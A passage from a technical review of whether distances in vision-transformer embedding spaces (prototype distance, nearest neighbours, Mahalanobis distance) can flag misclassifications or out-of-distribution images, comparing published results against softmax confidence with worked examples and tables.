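| Caltech-101 | chair | Windsor chair (wrong) | Windsor chair, 35.724 | Windsor chair, 36.523 | Windsor chair, 37.378 |

In each pair, the error is farther from its nearest prototype, by 31%, 33% and 59% respectively. Two other correct predictions on CIFAR-10, a ship and a plane, have distances of 28.145 and 30.670. A cutoff of 32 would separate the correct predictions from the errors in all eight examples.

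In the journal version, Angelov and colleagues kept all these distances and changed only the labelling. The preprint shows both the predicted and the true class beside each error. The journal version shows only the true class, next to a cross, so a reader could easily mistake "Chair" for the wrong prediction. The preprint also describes the embeddings as "normalised", but the journal version doesn't. The embeddings can't have been scaled to length one, because then no distance could exceed 2. Cosine distance might therefore rank the prototypes differently, but neither version reports it.

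Other figures in the preprint help to show how large these distances are. The ship lies 28 from its nearest prototype and 53 from its farthest. One figure gives some of its distances divided by the sum over all 5,000 prototypes, which implies an average of about 47. The plane lies 35.329 from one of the horse prototypes. The misclassified deer is 36.994 from its nearest horse, so by this measure it resembles that horse less than the plane resembles one. IDEAL called it a horse because every other prototype was farther still. (The comparison is rough. CIFAR-10's photographs are much smaller than STL-10's, and blur may bring their embeddings closer together.)

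### How much three pairs can show

Neither version explains how the authors chose these images or reports the distribution of distances over a test set. With averaged prototypes, the same ViT correctly classified 99.32% of STL-10's 8,000 test images and 94.07% of the 3,669 pet images, leaving about 54 and 220 errors respectively. One example of these errors from each dataset could easily be unrepresentative.

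If each pair were drawn at random and the AUROC were 0.5, all three pairs would still come out in the observed order one time in eight. With an AUROC of 0.37, they would do so about one time in twenty, so three pairs can't rule out even a score that is worse than guessing. All three errors also lie farther out than all three correct predictions, which is somewhat stronger evidence. If the datasets were interchangeable, this would happen by chance one time in twenty. Neither calculation applies if the images were chosen because they show the tendency clearly, as illustrative examples usually are.

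Some of the pairs are also fairer comparisons than others. Both pet photographs show Abyssinians, and both STL-10 images received the label "horse". The Caltech-101 pair has the largest gap, but it is the least informative of the three because it compares a chair with a camera. Chairs may vary more than cameras, in which case correctly classified chairs would also lie far from their prototypes.

The camera example also shows how much the result depends on which images became prototypes. Its two nearest prototypes are cameras at distances of 22.492 and 27.346, and the third is a camera at 40.898. If the clustering had not selected the first two, or anything else closer than the third, IDEAL would still have correctly predicted "camera", but at a distance of 40.898, which is larger than that of any of the three errors.

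A distance cutoff chosen on one dataset may not work on another, because the datasets have different numbers of prototypes per class. CIFAR-10 has about 500, STL-10 has 50, Oxford Pets has ten and Caltech-101 has six. With fewer prototypes, the nearest one tends to be farther away, so a distance of 35 could be unusual for a correct prediction on CIFAR-10 and ordinary for one on Caltech-101. Angelov and colleagues argue that distances can be compared between datasets because the frozen embedding is the same for all of them, but this only makes the units the same.

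### Relative distance and agreement

The other two measures can also be calculated from the printed labels. Where all three prototypes have the predicted label, the nearest prototype of another class must be at least as far away as the third, which gives a lower limit for relative distance.

| Example | Absolute distance | Relative distance | Agreement among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abyssinian, right | 26.093 | 1.06 | 2 of 3 |
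| Abyssinian called Bengal | 34.244 | 1.04 | 2 of 3 |
| Horse, right | 27.845 | at least 1.06 | 3 of 3 |
| Deer called horse | 36.994 | 1.18 | 2 of 3 |
| Camera, right | 22.492 | at least 1.82 | 3 of 3 |
| Chair called Windsor chair | 35.724 | at least 1.05 | 3 of 3 |

Absolute distance separates the correct from the incorrect predictions in these six examples, but relative distance and agreement do not. The misclassified deer has a higher relative distance than the correctly classified Abyssinian (1.18 against 1.06), so by this measure the deer prediction looks more likely to be correct. The two Abyssinians have almost the same relative distance and the same agreement, although one prediction is right and the other wrong. Six examples are too few to judge either measure, but they show that the measures can give conflicting results for the same image.

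### The Windsor chair

Caltech-101 treats "chair" and "Windsor chair" as separate classes, although a Windsor chair is a wooden chair whose legs and back spindles fit into a solid seat. The photograph is labeled "chair", and its three nearest prototypes are all Windsor chairs.

The picture may show a Windsor chair that somebody labelled "chair", in which case the prediction is right about the object but doesn't match the label. Or it may show another kind of chair, which the frozen ViT places among the Windsor chairs because they look alike. This kind of class overlap produces errors with well-matched neighbours.

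Whichever it was, the neighbours would give a viewer no reason to doubt the prediction, because all three have the predicted label and presumably look much like the test image. Only the distance of 35.724 suggests an error, and it is weak evidence without a correctly classified chair for comparison. Distance would have revealed the error if such chairs typically lie at 25 from their nearest prototype, but not if they typically lie at about 36.

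### What fine-tuning changes

Angelov and colleagues also applied IDEAL to embeddings from fine-tuned networks, training the ViT for ten more epochs (passes through the training set). The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the prototypes are k-means averages and when they are randomly picked training images.

| Embedding | Prototypes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen ViT | random images | 93.23% | 72.39% |
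| Frozen ViT | k-means averages | 95.59% | 79.12% |
| Fine-tuned ViT | random images | 98.56% | 89.90% |
| Fine-tuned ViT | k-means averages | 98.53% | 90.48% |

Selecting prototypes carefully adds 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 with the frozen embedding. After fine-tuning it adds 0.6, and on CIFAR-10 it makes no difference. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning pulls images of the same class together, so almost any of them can represent the class. This fits the tighter clusters that other researchers have measured in fine-tuned ViTs.

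The examples from the frozen model also can't be used to predict how distances behave after fine-tuning, when an error may sit deep inside the wrong cluster. The paper reports no fine-tuned distances for the pets, STL-10 or Caltech-101, so readers can't check whether the Bengal error or the deer would still stand out.

Fine-tuning can lower accuracy on other tasks. After the ViT was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its embeddings gave 73.49% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with k-means prototypes, compared with 79.12% for the frozen network. The fine-tuned embedding had apparently lost some distinctions that CIFAR-10's ten classes didn't require.

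### Birds with coloured squares

A further experiment tested what happens when the training images contain a misleading clue. It used five species from CUB, a collection of bird photographs. As in an earlier design, coloured squares had been painted onto training images of three of the species. Every training photograph of a crested auklet, for example, had a blue square. The test images had no squares, so a classifier that relied on the squares would fail.

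They fine-tuned one copy of the ViT on the marked images for 15 epochs and left another frozen. The scores below are F1 in percent, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a class's predictions that are right) and recall (the share of its images that the classifier finds). The prototype methods used 15 prototypes, about three per species.

| Classifier | Original training images | Marked training images |
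|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViT, own output layer | 93.92 | 69.06 |
| Fine-tuned ViT, averaged prototypes | 92.85 | 66.58 |
| Fine-tuned ViT, real-image prototypes | 92.80 | 73.99 |
| Frozen ViT, averaged prototypes | 90.67 | 80.70 |
| Frozen ViT, real-image prototypes | 88.57 | 82.88 |

Fine-tuning raised scores by two to four points on the original images but lowered them by 9 to 14 on the marked ones. The fine-tuned results varied over the five runs, with intervals of up to 5.8 points either way, but the gap is large enough to be convincing for this ViT. The result doesn't extend to every network. With real-image prototypes and marked training data, two convolutional networks scored higher after fine-tuning than when frozen. ResNet-50 rose from 67.68 to 69.03, and VGG-16 from 64.13 to 71.00.

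F1 measures mistakes but not whether distance could have caught them. The only example that addresses this is an image of a black-footed albatross, a species whose training images had squares. The frozen model classifies it correctly, but the fine-tuned model labels it a sooty albatross, a similar species whose training images had no squares.

| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Farthest prototype |
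|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen (right) | black-footed, 39.120 | sooty, 39.138 | black-footed, 39.164 | groove-billed ani, 39.925 |
| Fine-tuned (wrong) | sooty, 39.182 | sooty, 39.346 | sooty, 39.436 | groove-billed ani, 39.890 |

The distances 39.120 and 39.182 come from two different embedding spaces, so comparing them doesn't show whether the error is farther out. Doubling every number in the fine-tuned model's embeddings would double its distances without changing any prediction.

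Distances to different prototypes can be meaningfully compared within each embedding space. The frozen model's correct prediction has a margin of 0.018, or a relative distance of 1.0005, and one of its three nearest prototypes belongs to the rival species. In the fine-tuned model, all three nearest prototypes belong to the wrongly predicted species, and the relative distance is at least 1.006. The wrong prediction therefore has stronger support than the correct one in both prototype agreement and relative distance.

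This probably happened because the fine-tuned network learned to associate black-footed albatrosses with their squares, so an unmarked test bird looks more like the unmarked sooty albatrosses. To support this, Angelov and colleagues compared whole groups using the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one cloud of points would have to move to match another. In the fine-tuned space, the black-footed albatrosses in the test set were closer as a group to the training images of sooty albatrosses. This suggests that the single example is part of a wider shift, and that fine-tuning can bring misleading neighbours close even when the embedding worked well beforehand.

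The authors state that the frozen experiment uses the same pretrained feature spaces as the others. If so, the distances are comparable, and the albatross, a correct prediction at 39.120, is farther out than the Bengal error at 34.244, the Windsor chair at 35.724 and the deer at 36.994. The cutoff of 32 that separated the first eight examples would reject it. The albatross may be this far out partly because each species has only about three prototypes.

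The albatross, though, is oddly almost equally far from every prototype. The distance to its farthest, the groove-billed ani (a black bird in the cuckoo family), is only 0.8 greater than the distance to its nearest. For the correctly classified horse, the distances range from 27.8 to 52.5. The paper doesn't discuss this difference, which an unreported change in image processing could explain. The albatross is therefore a possible but weak counterexample to a single cutoff for all datasets.

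### A misclassified nine

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*, give a similar pair of examples from a feed-forward network, which is much simpler than a ViT and has no patches or attention. They trained it on MNIST's handwritten digits and, for two test images, found the nearest training images in two of its hidden layers. The network correctly classified one test image, an 8, but misclassified the other, a 9, as a 5.

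The misclassified 9 was twice as far from its neighbours as the 8 in the first of these layers and five times as far in the second. Both ratios are larger than the 1.3 to 1.6 in the IDEAL pairs, but because the spaces are so different, the ratios are weak evidence of which would detect errors better. This network had trained on the digits themselves, so its layers are closer to a fine-tuned embedding than to a frozen one. This example has the same weaknesses as the IDEAL pairs: there is only one error, the comparison is with a different digit, and the authors don't explain how they chose the two images.

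The neighbours' labels are at least as informative as their distances. All of the 8's neighbours were eights in both layers. The 9's neighbours were all nines in the first layer and a mixture of nines and fives in the second, so none of its first-layer neighbours supported the prediction "5". IDEAL's prediction could never contradict its neighbours so completely, but this network, like an ordinary ViT, makes its decision in a separate output layer.

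## Whole test sets: accuracy after distant images are rejected

A handful of examples can't show how often errors lie far from the training data. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) measured distances over whole test sets and calculated how much a classifier's accuracy rises when the most distant images are removed. They tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet, three of them DeiTs (ViTs trained on ImageNet alone) and three convolutional networks. The distances came from separate, frozen embedding models, so they reflect where those models, rather than the classifier, place an image.

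### Accepting and rejecting predictions

The method, called Embedding Density, first computes and stores an embedding of every ImageNet training image. The authors then take three quarters of ImageNet-V2, a test set that other researchers collected later by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and find each image's nearest neighbours by cosine distance. The method accepts a prediction if at least N training images lie within a distance L of the test image, and rejects it otherwise.

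This amounts to a cutoff on the distance to the N-th nearest neighbour. Suppose an image's three nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.31. With N = 3 and L = 0.25, the method rejects the prediction because only two neighbours are within 0.25. With L = 0.35, it accepts the prediction. When N is 1, the rule uses only the absolute distance to the nearest neighbour.

Raising L increases coverage, so each value of L gives one point on a curve of accuracy against coverage. Kazanskii and Kasianov choose the N with the best curve on the tuning images. They use the same N on the remaining quarter of ImageNet-V2 and on about 10,000 images from ObjectNet, a dataset of everyday objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. They include only the ObjectNet classes that are also in ImageNet, so the model can predict the correct class for every image.

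### Normalized confidence gain

To summarise a curve in one number, the authors compare it with the classifier's accuracy A on all images. Their normalized confidence gain is an area divided by the largest area possible, which is the same as

gain = (average accuracy − A) / (1 − A)

where the average runs over all coverages from 10% to 100%. They leave out lower coverages because so few images remain there that the curve becomes noisy.

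For the ten invented predictions from the first section, accuracy was 100% at coverages of 10% to 30%, then 75%, 80%, 83%, 86%, 75%, 78% and, at full coverage, 70%. Joining these points with straight lines gives an average accuracy of 84.6%. With A at 70%, the gain is (0.846 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.49.

A gain of 0 means that rejecting distant images doesn't help on average, and a negative gain means that it hurts accuracy. A classifier that makes mistakes can't reach a gain of 1, which the paper describes as the ideal, because accuracy has to return to A once every image is accepted. Even if the three errors had been the three most distant of the ten images, the gain would have been only 0.82.

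This ceiling depends on A. A perfect ranking keeps accuracy at 100% until it runs out of correct predictions, at coverage A. After that, accuracy at coverage c is A/c. For A above 10%, averaging over coverage gives

ceiling = (0.1A − 0.1 − A ln A) / (0.9 (1 − A))

which is 0.81 for a classifier that is right 70% of the time and 0.43 for one that is right 27% of the time. Gains on easy and hard test sets are therefore not directly comparable.

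### DeiT-Base on two test sets

The table shows the results for DeiT-Base, the largest of the three ViT classifiers, with embeddings from DINOv2 ViT-B/14. The ranges are standard deviations across three groups of images with no classes in common. The last two columns follow from the formulas above.

| Test set | Accuracy on all images | Normalized gain | Ceiling | Average accuracy with rejection |
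|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 69.6% ± 1.4 | 0.449 ± 0.077 | 0.81 | 83.2% |
| ObjectNet | 26.9% ± 5.9 | 0.214 ± 0.153 | 0.43 | 42.5% |

Rejecting distant images improves accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by a large and fairly consistent amount. Misclassified images tend to lie farther from the training images in this embedding, which is the opposite of what happened with the two overlapping classes on a line.

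The gain on ObjectNet is less than half as large as on ImageNet-V2, mostly because its ceiling is lower. The gain is 55% of its ceiling on ImageNet-V2 and 50% on ObjectNet. If distances were normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong predictions, these gains would correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.75 and 0.77. Kazanskii and Kasianov also attribute the smaller gain largely to the classifiers' low accuracy on ObjectNet.

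The ObjectNet result is much less certain, however. The gain averaged 0.214 across three groups, with a standard deviation of 0.153, so the lowest group's gain can't have been above about 0.13. Distance therefore helped little for some kinds of object. Even among the ObjectNet images close enough to the training images to be accepted, more than half of the predictions were wrong on average.

### Which embedding, and how many neighbours

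The gains depend heavily on the embedding model. These are the gains for DeiT-Base with each of the six models, along with the N that worked best in tuning.

| Embedding model | Numbers per image | Best N | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 (convolutional) | 1,000 | 1 | 0.194 | 0.044 |
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 384 | 1 | 0.357 | 0.059 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 768 | 1 | 0.390 | 0.079 |
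| DINO ViT-B/8 | 768 | 1 | 0.414 | 0.132 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 384 | 4 | 0.404 | 0.189 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 768 | 24 | 0.449 | 0.214 |

The number of dimensions explains little of the difference in gains. MobileNet-V2 has the most dimensions and the smallest gains, while the small DINOv2 model has half as many dimensions as the larger DINO ViT-B/16 but beats it. Kazanskii and Kasianov credit DINOv2's pretraining data, 142 million varied images compared with DINO's 1.28 million from ImageNet. This is plausible, but the training method also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

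For most of the embedding models, the distance to the single nearest neighbour worked best. With DINOv2 ViT-B/14, the best N ranged from 7 to 60, depending on the classifier. The authors suspect that more capable embedding models benefit from more neighbours. One possible reason is that the distance to the 24th neighbour measures how crowded a region is, while a single neighbour may be close by chance. Only one of the six models clearly shows this pattern, so the evidence for a general rule is weak.

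Another experiment combined the embedding models by letting the best one accept some predictions and passing the rest to the others. For DeiT-Base, this gave gains of 0.361 and 0.141, both lower than DINOv2 ViT-B/14 achieved alone.

### Hard images or unsupported predictions

DeiT-Base and ResNet-50 ended up with the same embedding model and the same N of 24. The method therefore ranks the test images identically for both, although DeiT-Base is a ViT and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. Their gains on ImageNet-V2 were almost the same, at 0.449 and 0.446. For all six classifiers, the gain with DINOv2 ViT-B/14 was between 51% and 56% of its ceiling.

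This suggests that the distances identify images that are hard for classifiers in general. They can't show that a particular prediction lacks support, because they don't depend on the prediction. They also don't show whether DeiT-Base's own embeddings would separate its errors from its correct predictions. Its training on ImageNet labels may have pulled a misclassified image into the middle of the wrong class, while DINOv2, which learned without labels, leaves the image at a distance. The results may therefore not apply to neighbour searches in the classifier's own embedding space.

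Both test sets were also collected separately from ImageNet. The study doesn't report gains on ImageNet's standard validation images, which come from the same collection as the training set. If unfamiliar images cause a smaller share of the errors there, rejecting distant images should improve accuracy less.

### Near chance on the same test set

The paper also compares its distance score with three established methods, but for out-of-distribution detection, where the scores are used to distinguish ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet images from ImageNet images.

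The energy score combines all the class scores zₖ from the classification layer into −T log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T), where T is an adjustable constant called the temperature. ODIN rescales the class scores by a temperature, can shift the pixels slightly in a direction chosen from the classifier's gradients, and then takes the softmax confidence. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding x is from an average μ, relative to how much embeddings normally vary in each direction:

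d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes that variation. If embeddings have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a step of length 2 counts as a distance of 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second.

| Score | Network | AUROC, ImageNet-V2 | AUROC, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.587 | 0.851 |
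| Energy | DeiT-Tiny | 0.586 | 0.798 |
| ODIN | DeiT-Tiny | 0.588 | 0.888 |
| Mahalanobis | DeiT-Tiny | 0.585 | 0.724 |

An AUROC of 0.587 means that a random ImageNet-V2 image lies farther from the training set than a random ImageNet image 58.7% of the time, which is close to guessing. ImageNet-V2 was meant to resemble ImageNet, so the two should be hard to tell apart with any score. The low AUROC does not show that distance fails on ImageNet-V2, since distances from the same embedding model gave a gain of 0.449 when the task was to find wrong predictions within that test set.

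On ObjectNet the AUROC is much higher, because its photographs look different. A detector that rejected them all would be perfect at this task, but it would discard the 27% that DeiT-Base classifies correctly. Kazanskii and Kasianov warn that the comparison is not controlled, since their score uses a different network from the other three scores.

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar image, which helps to explain this. "Shifted" images look different from the training data but belong to the same classes, so a classifier can still get them right. Other images belong to classes the classifier never learned. ObjectNet, as used here, contains shifted images, whereas most research on out-of-distribution detection with ViTs concerns images from unlearned classes.

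### Images of new classes

Faulty test sets distorted early results on new classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several collections that researchers had used as outliers for ImageNet. In three of these collections, more than half of the images contained an object from an ImageNet class. A detector that correctly recognised the object and accepted the image was therefore counted as wrong. They built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image for ImageNet objects themselves.

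The Mahalanobis score is the distance from an image's embedding to the nearest class average. It was compared with nearest-neighbour distance on two ViT-B models, both using 384-pixel images. On the model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,800 classes, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.859 for nearest-neighbour distance. On the model without this extra pretraining, the figures were 0.865 and 0.797.

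Even the best detector failed on some classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, it also accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often confused with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. The classifier was wrong about these images even though they lie close to the training data.

Pretraining also affects whether the Mahalanobis distance works. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared a ViT-B with a SwinV2-B, a related transformer that limits attention to small windows of the image. The SwinV2-B classified images more accurately (87.1% against 84.5%), but its Mahalanobis detector accepted 58.2% of NINCO images, compared with 31.3% for the ViT-B's. The SwinV2-B's embeddings varied widely in length, and images with short embeddings appeared close to the training data regardless of their content. Scaling every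 embedding to length one before computing the distance reduced this problem and consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models.

The table gives Kim and Yoon's 2026 AUROCs for these methods with a ViT-B on NINCO and on SSB-Hard, a set of classes chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet's. Their own method, MahaVar, adds a term for how much an image's distances to the different classes vary.

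| Score | NINCO | SSB-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.781 | 0.690 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine) | 0.822 | 0.665 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.864 | 0.714 |
| Mahalanobis, embeddings scaled to length one | 0.872 | 0.725 |
| MahaVar | 0.875 | 0.731 |

The nearest-neighbour score may be at a disadvantage here because it used the third-nearest image in a random 1% of the training set, which has only about 13 images per class. The SSB-Hard results probably understate how well all five methods perform, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 41.6% of the SSB-Hard images they checked. A detector shouldn't separate those images from ordinary ImageNet ones, so even a perfect detector would score only about 0.79.

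On other pairs of datasets, distances in frozen embeddings separate the two datasets almost perfectly. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a Mahalanobis distance that needs no class labels and reports an average AUROC over nine tests of 0.975 with DINOv2 ViT-B and 0.990 with DINOv3 ViT-B.

### Why a good outlier detector can miss errors

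None of these AUROCs depends on which ImageNet images the classifier got wrong. Suppose the classifier labels one husky photograph correctly and another "malamute". Swapping their distances would leave the out-of-distribution AUROC unchanged but would usually change the AUROC for error detection. A detector with a perfect score on NINCO could therefore rank the classifier's ImageNet mistakes well, badly or at random.

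Bitterwolf and colleagues' pretrained ViT-B classifies about 86% of ImageNet validation images correctly, so it makes about 14 errors per 100 images. The usual threshold accepts 95 of those 100. Even if all five rejected images were errors, nine of the 14 errors would still be accepted. If distance were unrelated to errors, about 13 would be accepted. The benchmark result would be the same in both cases.

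### Estimating accuracy from what happened to the neighbours

Neighbours can also be used to estimate how accurate a classifier is near a given image. *OCCAM* (Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan, 2025) does this to save money by sending easy images to cheap classifiers and hard ones to expensive classifiers. It runs every classifier on a set of labelled images and records how well each classifier does on each image. For a new image, it draws several samples from this set, finds the nearest neighbour in each sample, and averages each classifier's results on those neighbours.

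The quantity they estimate is s(x), the probability that the classifier gives to the true class of image x. A neighbour x′ is a useful guide if s can't change too fast, meaning that for some constant M

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ M · d(x, x′)

Suppose M is 2 and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to a neighbour's true class. If the neighbour is 0.05 away, s(x) must be at least 0.8, but if it is 0.5 away, s(x) could take any value.

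Unlike in Embedding Density, a close neighbour here makes the estimate more precise, whether that estimate is high or low. If a husky photograph lies very close to labelled huskies that the classifier called malamutes, the prediction looks safe by absolute distance, but OCCAM's estimate would be low. In principle, this approach can therefore flag errors on images that lie close to labelled ones. It needs labelled images on which the classifier performs as it does on new data, which may not be true of its own training images.

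The bound requires the classifier's output to change gradually from image to image, and any two images from different classes to be at least some fixed distance r apart. If r is tiny, M has to be very large and the bound becomes useless. The guarantees also assume that the labelled and new images come from the same population, which wouldn't be true of ImageNet and ObjectNet.

Ding and colleagues support the separation condition by showing that images from different classes are typically far apart in several embedding spaces, but the condition concerns the closest pair. They also found 8 duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 ImageNet images, and the distance between such duplicates is zero. Where images of huskies and malamutes overlap in the embedding space, we can still tell from the neighbours' results how often the classifier is right, but not which images it gets wrong.

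In their largest experiment, Ding and colleagues used OCCAM with ResNet-18 embeddings to choose among 12 ImageNet classifiers, three of them ViTs. OCCAM cut costs by 40% and lost 0.80 points of accuracy compared with always using the most expensive classifier. Based on the paper's figures for each model, randomly dividing the images between ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 at the same total cost would lose about 0.94 points. Using the neighbours therefore improved on a random split by only about 0.14 points, although OCCAM's budget also covered computing the embeddings.

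## Distance compared with the classifier's own confidence

A softmax classifier already gives a confidence for every prediction without extra computation, while distances require storing a set of embeddings and searching it. The added storage and computation are worthwhile only if distances rank errors better than confidence does, or catch errors that confidence misses. The results for Embedding Density don't show whether distances do either, because Kazanskii and Kasianov compared it with the classifiers' own scores only on out-of-distribution detection.

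### Softmax confidence against Mahalanobis distance

In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues published FD-Shifts, a large comparison of scores for detecting a classifier's errors. They tested convolutional networks and a ViT pretrained on ImageNet. The scores included softmax confidence, several variants of it, and the outputs of networks trained to predict their own mistakes. For the ViT, the researchers also tested the Mahalanobis distance in its embeddings. No method beat the simple softmax scores across all the tests.

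The table shows the ViT's results on six datasets. Three are new here. iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras, BREEDS ImageNet photographs in broad classes, and CAMELYON microscope images of tissue. Each cell gives the AUROC for softmax confidence, then for Mahalanobis distance.

| Dataset | Ordinary test images | New varieties of known classes | Corrupted images | Similar new classes |
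|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.865 / 0.677 | 0.890 / 0.692 | – | 0.861 / 0.713 |
| BREEDS | 0.943 / 0.852 | 0.782 / 0.634 | – | – |
| CAMELYON | 0.981 / 0.779 | 0.786 / 0.682 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.903 / 0.830 | 0.818 / 0.576 | 0.873 / 0.818 | 0.919 / 0.943 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 / 0.904 | – | 0.928 / 0.861 | 0.972 / 0.982 |
| SVHN | 0.902 / 0.864 | – | – | 0.938 / 0.973 |

On ordinary test images, confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions better than Mahalanobis distance on all six datasets, with an average score of 0.924 against 0.818. Distance was still far better than guessing, so errors tended to lie farther out in this ViT's embedding space.

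Confidence also separated correct from incorrect predictions better than distance did in all six tests on new varieties and corrupted images. On new varieties of CIFAR-100's classes, distance's score fell to 0.576, close to guessing. This is probably because an image of a new variety is unfamiliar whether or not the classifier labels it correctly.

Distance did better on new classes, where every prediction is wrong. For these tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out the classifier's mistakes on known classes, so a score only had to separate new-class images from correctly classified ordinary ones. Distance won three of the four tests with similar new classes. It also won five of seven with very different ones, such as photographs of objects shown to a classifier of house numbers. (That count uses their main measure, the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all possible cutoffs.)

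The study also found that rounding can make confidence look worse than it is. A ViT is often so confident that its probabilities round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. For example, 0.99999999 and 0.9999999999 both become 1, so the two predictions can no longer be ranked by confidence. On CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of the images and lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.949 to 0.859. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.904, so with 32-bit numbers it would have appeared to be the better error detector. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers to avoid this. Any claim that distance beats a ViT's confidence should be checked for the same rounding problem.

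These results are four years old and don't cover nearest neighbours or relative distance, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's 2025 finding on misclassifications suggests the same conclusion.

### Error prediction on ViT-Large

More recently, Beigelman and Freiman (2026, *LogitDynamics*) tried to predict the errors of a ViT-Large on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and Places365, which contains scenes in 365 classes. Their only distance-based method again used Mahalanobis distance, but in a stronger form. They computed the distance to the nearest class average at several layers of the network, then trained a linear classifier to predict errors from all these distances.

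They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision (the share of flagged predictions that are wrong) over all levels of recall (the share of errors caught). Random guessing scores about the same as the classifier's error rate, so the values are not comparable with AUROCs or between datasets.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (the error rate) | 0.203 | 0.069 | 0.445 |
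| Mahalanobis distances, trained | 0.324 | 0.106 | 0.495 |
| Linear probe, trained | 0.542 | 0.305 | 0.574 |
| Entropy | 0.577 | 0.397 | 0.704 |
| Highest class scores, trained | 0.610 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| LogitDynamics, trained | 0.646 | 0.443 | 0.723 |

Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, and is zero when one class has all the probability. It needs no training and no stored images, yet it beat the trained combination of distances by a wide margin on all three datasets. On Places365, the distances were only slightly better than guessing. The CIFAR-100 figures are the least certain, because the held-out test set had 1,500 images and only about 100 errors.

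The linear probe helps explain why distance did so badly. This linear classifier, trained to predict errors directly from the ViT's internal vectors, scored 0.542 on ImageNet. The vectors therefore contain a good deal of information about errors that distances to class averages do not capture.

LogitDynamics adds a small classification layer to each of the later layers and records how the scores of the leading classes change from layer to layer. A prediction is more suspect if the leading class keeps changing until late in the network. On ImageNet, this method beat a classifier trained only on the highest final scores by 0.036. The final output therefore misses some detectable errors, but these results are not evidence that Mahalanobis distance would find them.

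In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) trained linear classification layers on three frozen transformers (ViT-B/16, DeiT-B and Swin-B) and tested them on four datasets, one of them retinal scans. Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.891, and the margin (the gap between the two highest class scores) reached 0.895. Kalita and Singh tried Mahalanobis distance only on convolutional networks. A distance score for similar frozen transformers would have to exceed about 0.89 on such data to replace confidence.

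### What distance could add

A score that is worse than confidence can still be useful if it catches different errors. There is a geometric reason to think that distance might. If a vector v is at right angles to every weight vector wₖ in the classification layer, then

wₖ·(x + v) + bₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ

If v is orthogonal to every class's weight vector, moving the embedding from x to x + v leaves every class score unchanged, so the prediction and its confidence don't change either. The distance to the training images can still change a great deal. With ten classes and a 768-dimensional embedding, at least 758 independent directions have no effect on confidence. There may be no such directions with 1,000 classes, because the weight vectors can span all 768 dimensions.

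This shows that distance can contain information that confidence lacks, but that information may not be related to errors. If the ignored directions describe lighting or background features unrelated to whether the prediction is right, they only add noise to the distance.

Kalita and Singh prove that the best possible error detector for a given set of signals is the probability of an error given those signals. Distance can therefore improve error detection beyond the class scores only if it still differs between right and wrong predictions among images with the same scores. One way to test this would be to collect predictions with nearly equal class scores and check whether the wrong ones have larger distances.

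Kalita and Singh applied this test to a different signal, the stability of a prediction when the image is slightly rotated, blurred or otherwise altered. On frozen convolutional networks, their stability score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82. Among images with similar margins, however, the size of the change in class scores detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.515. Adding the two parts of the stability score to a model that already used confidence and margin changed its result by about 0.001, so the score added little to what those two measures already detected.

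### A combination that ranked errors worse

ShiftGuard, Gogulapati's experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested whether distance adds anything to confidence. The classifier got 708 of the 10,000 test images wrong. Softmax confidence detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for the distance to the average embedding of the predicted class. That distance averaged 0.714 for wrong predictions and 0.558 for correct ones.

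Gogulapati then combined the signals by logistic regression, which adds the signals with learned weights and converts the sum to an estimated probability of error. Confidence and entropy together reached 0.924, and adding distance lowered this to 0.881. The drop (95% interval 0.035 to 0.049) is much larger than the choice of test images could explain. The table gives the number of errors among the accepted predictions.

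| Predictions accepted | Confidence | Distance | Confidence, entropy and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 9,000 | 283 | 461 | 286 |

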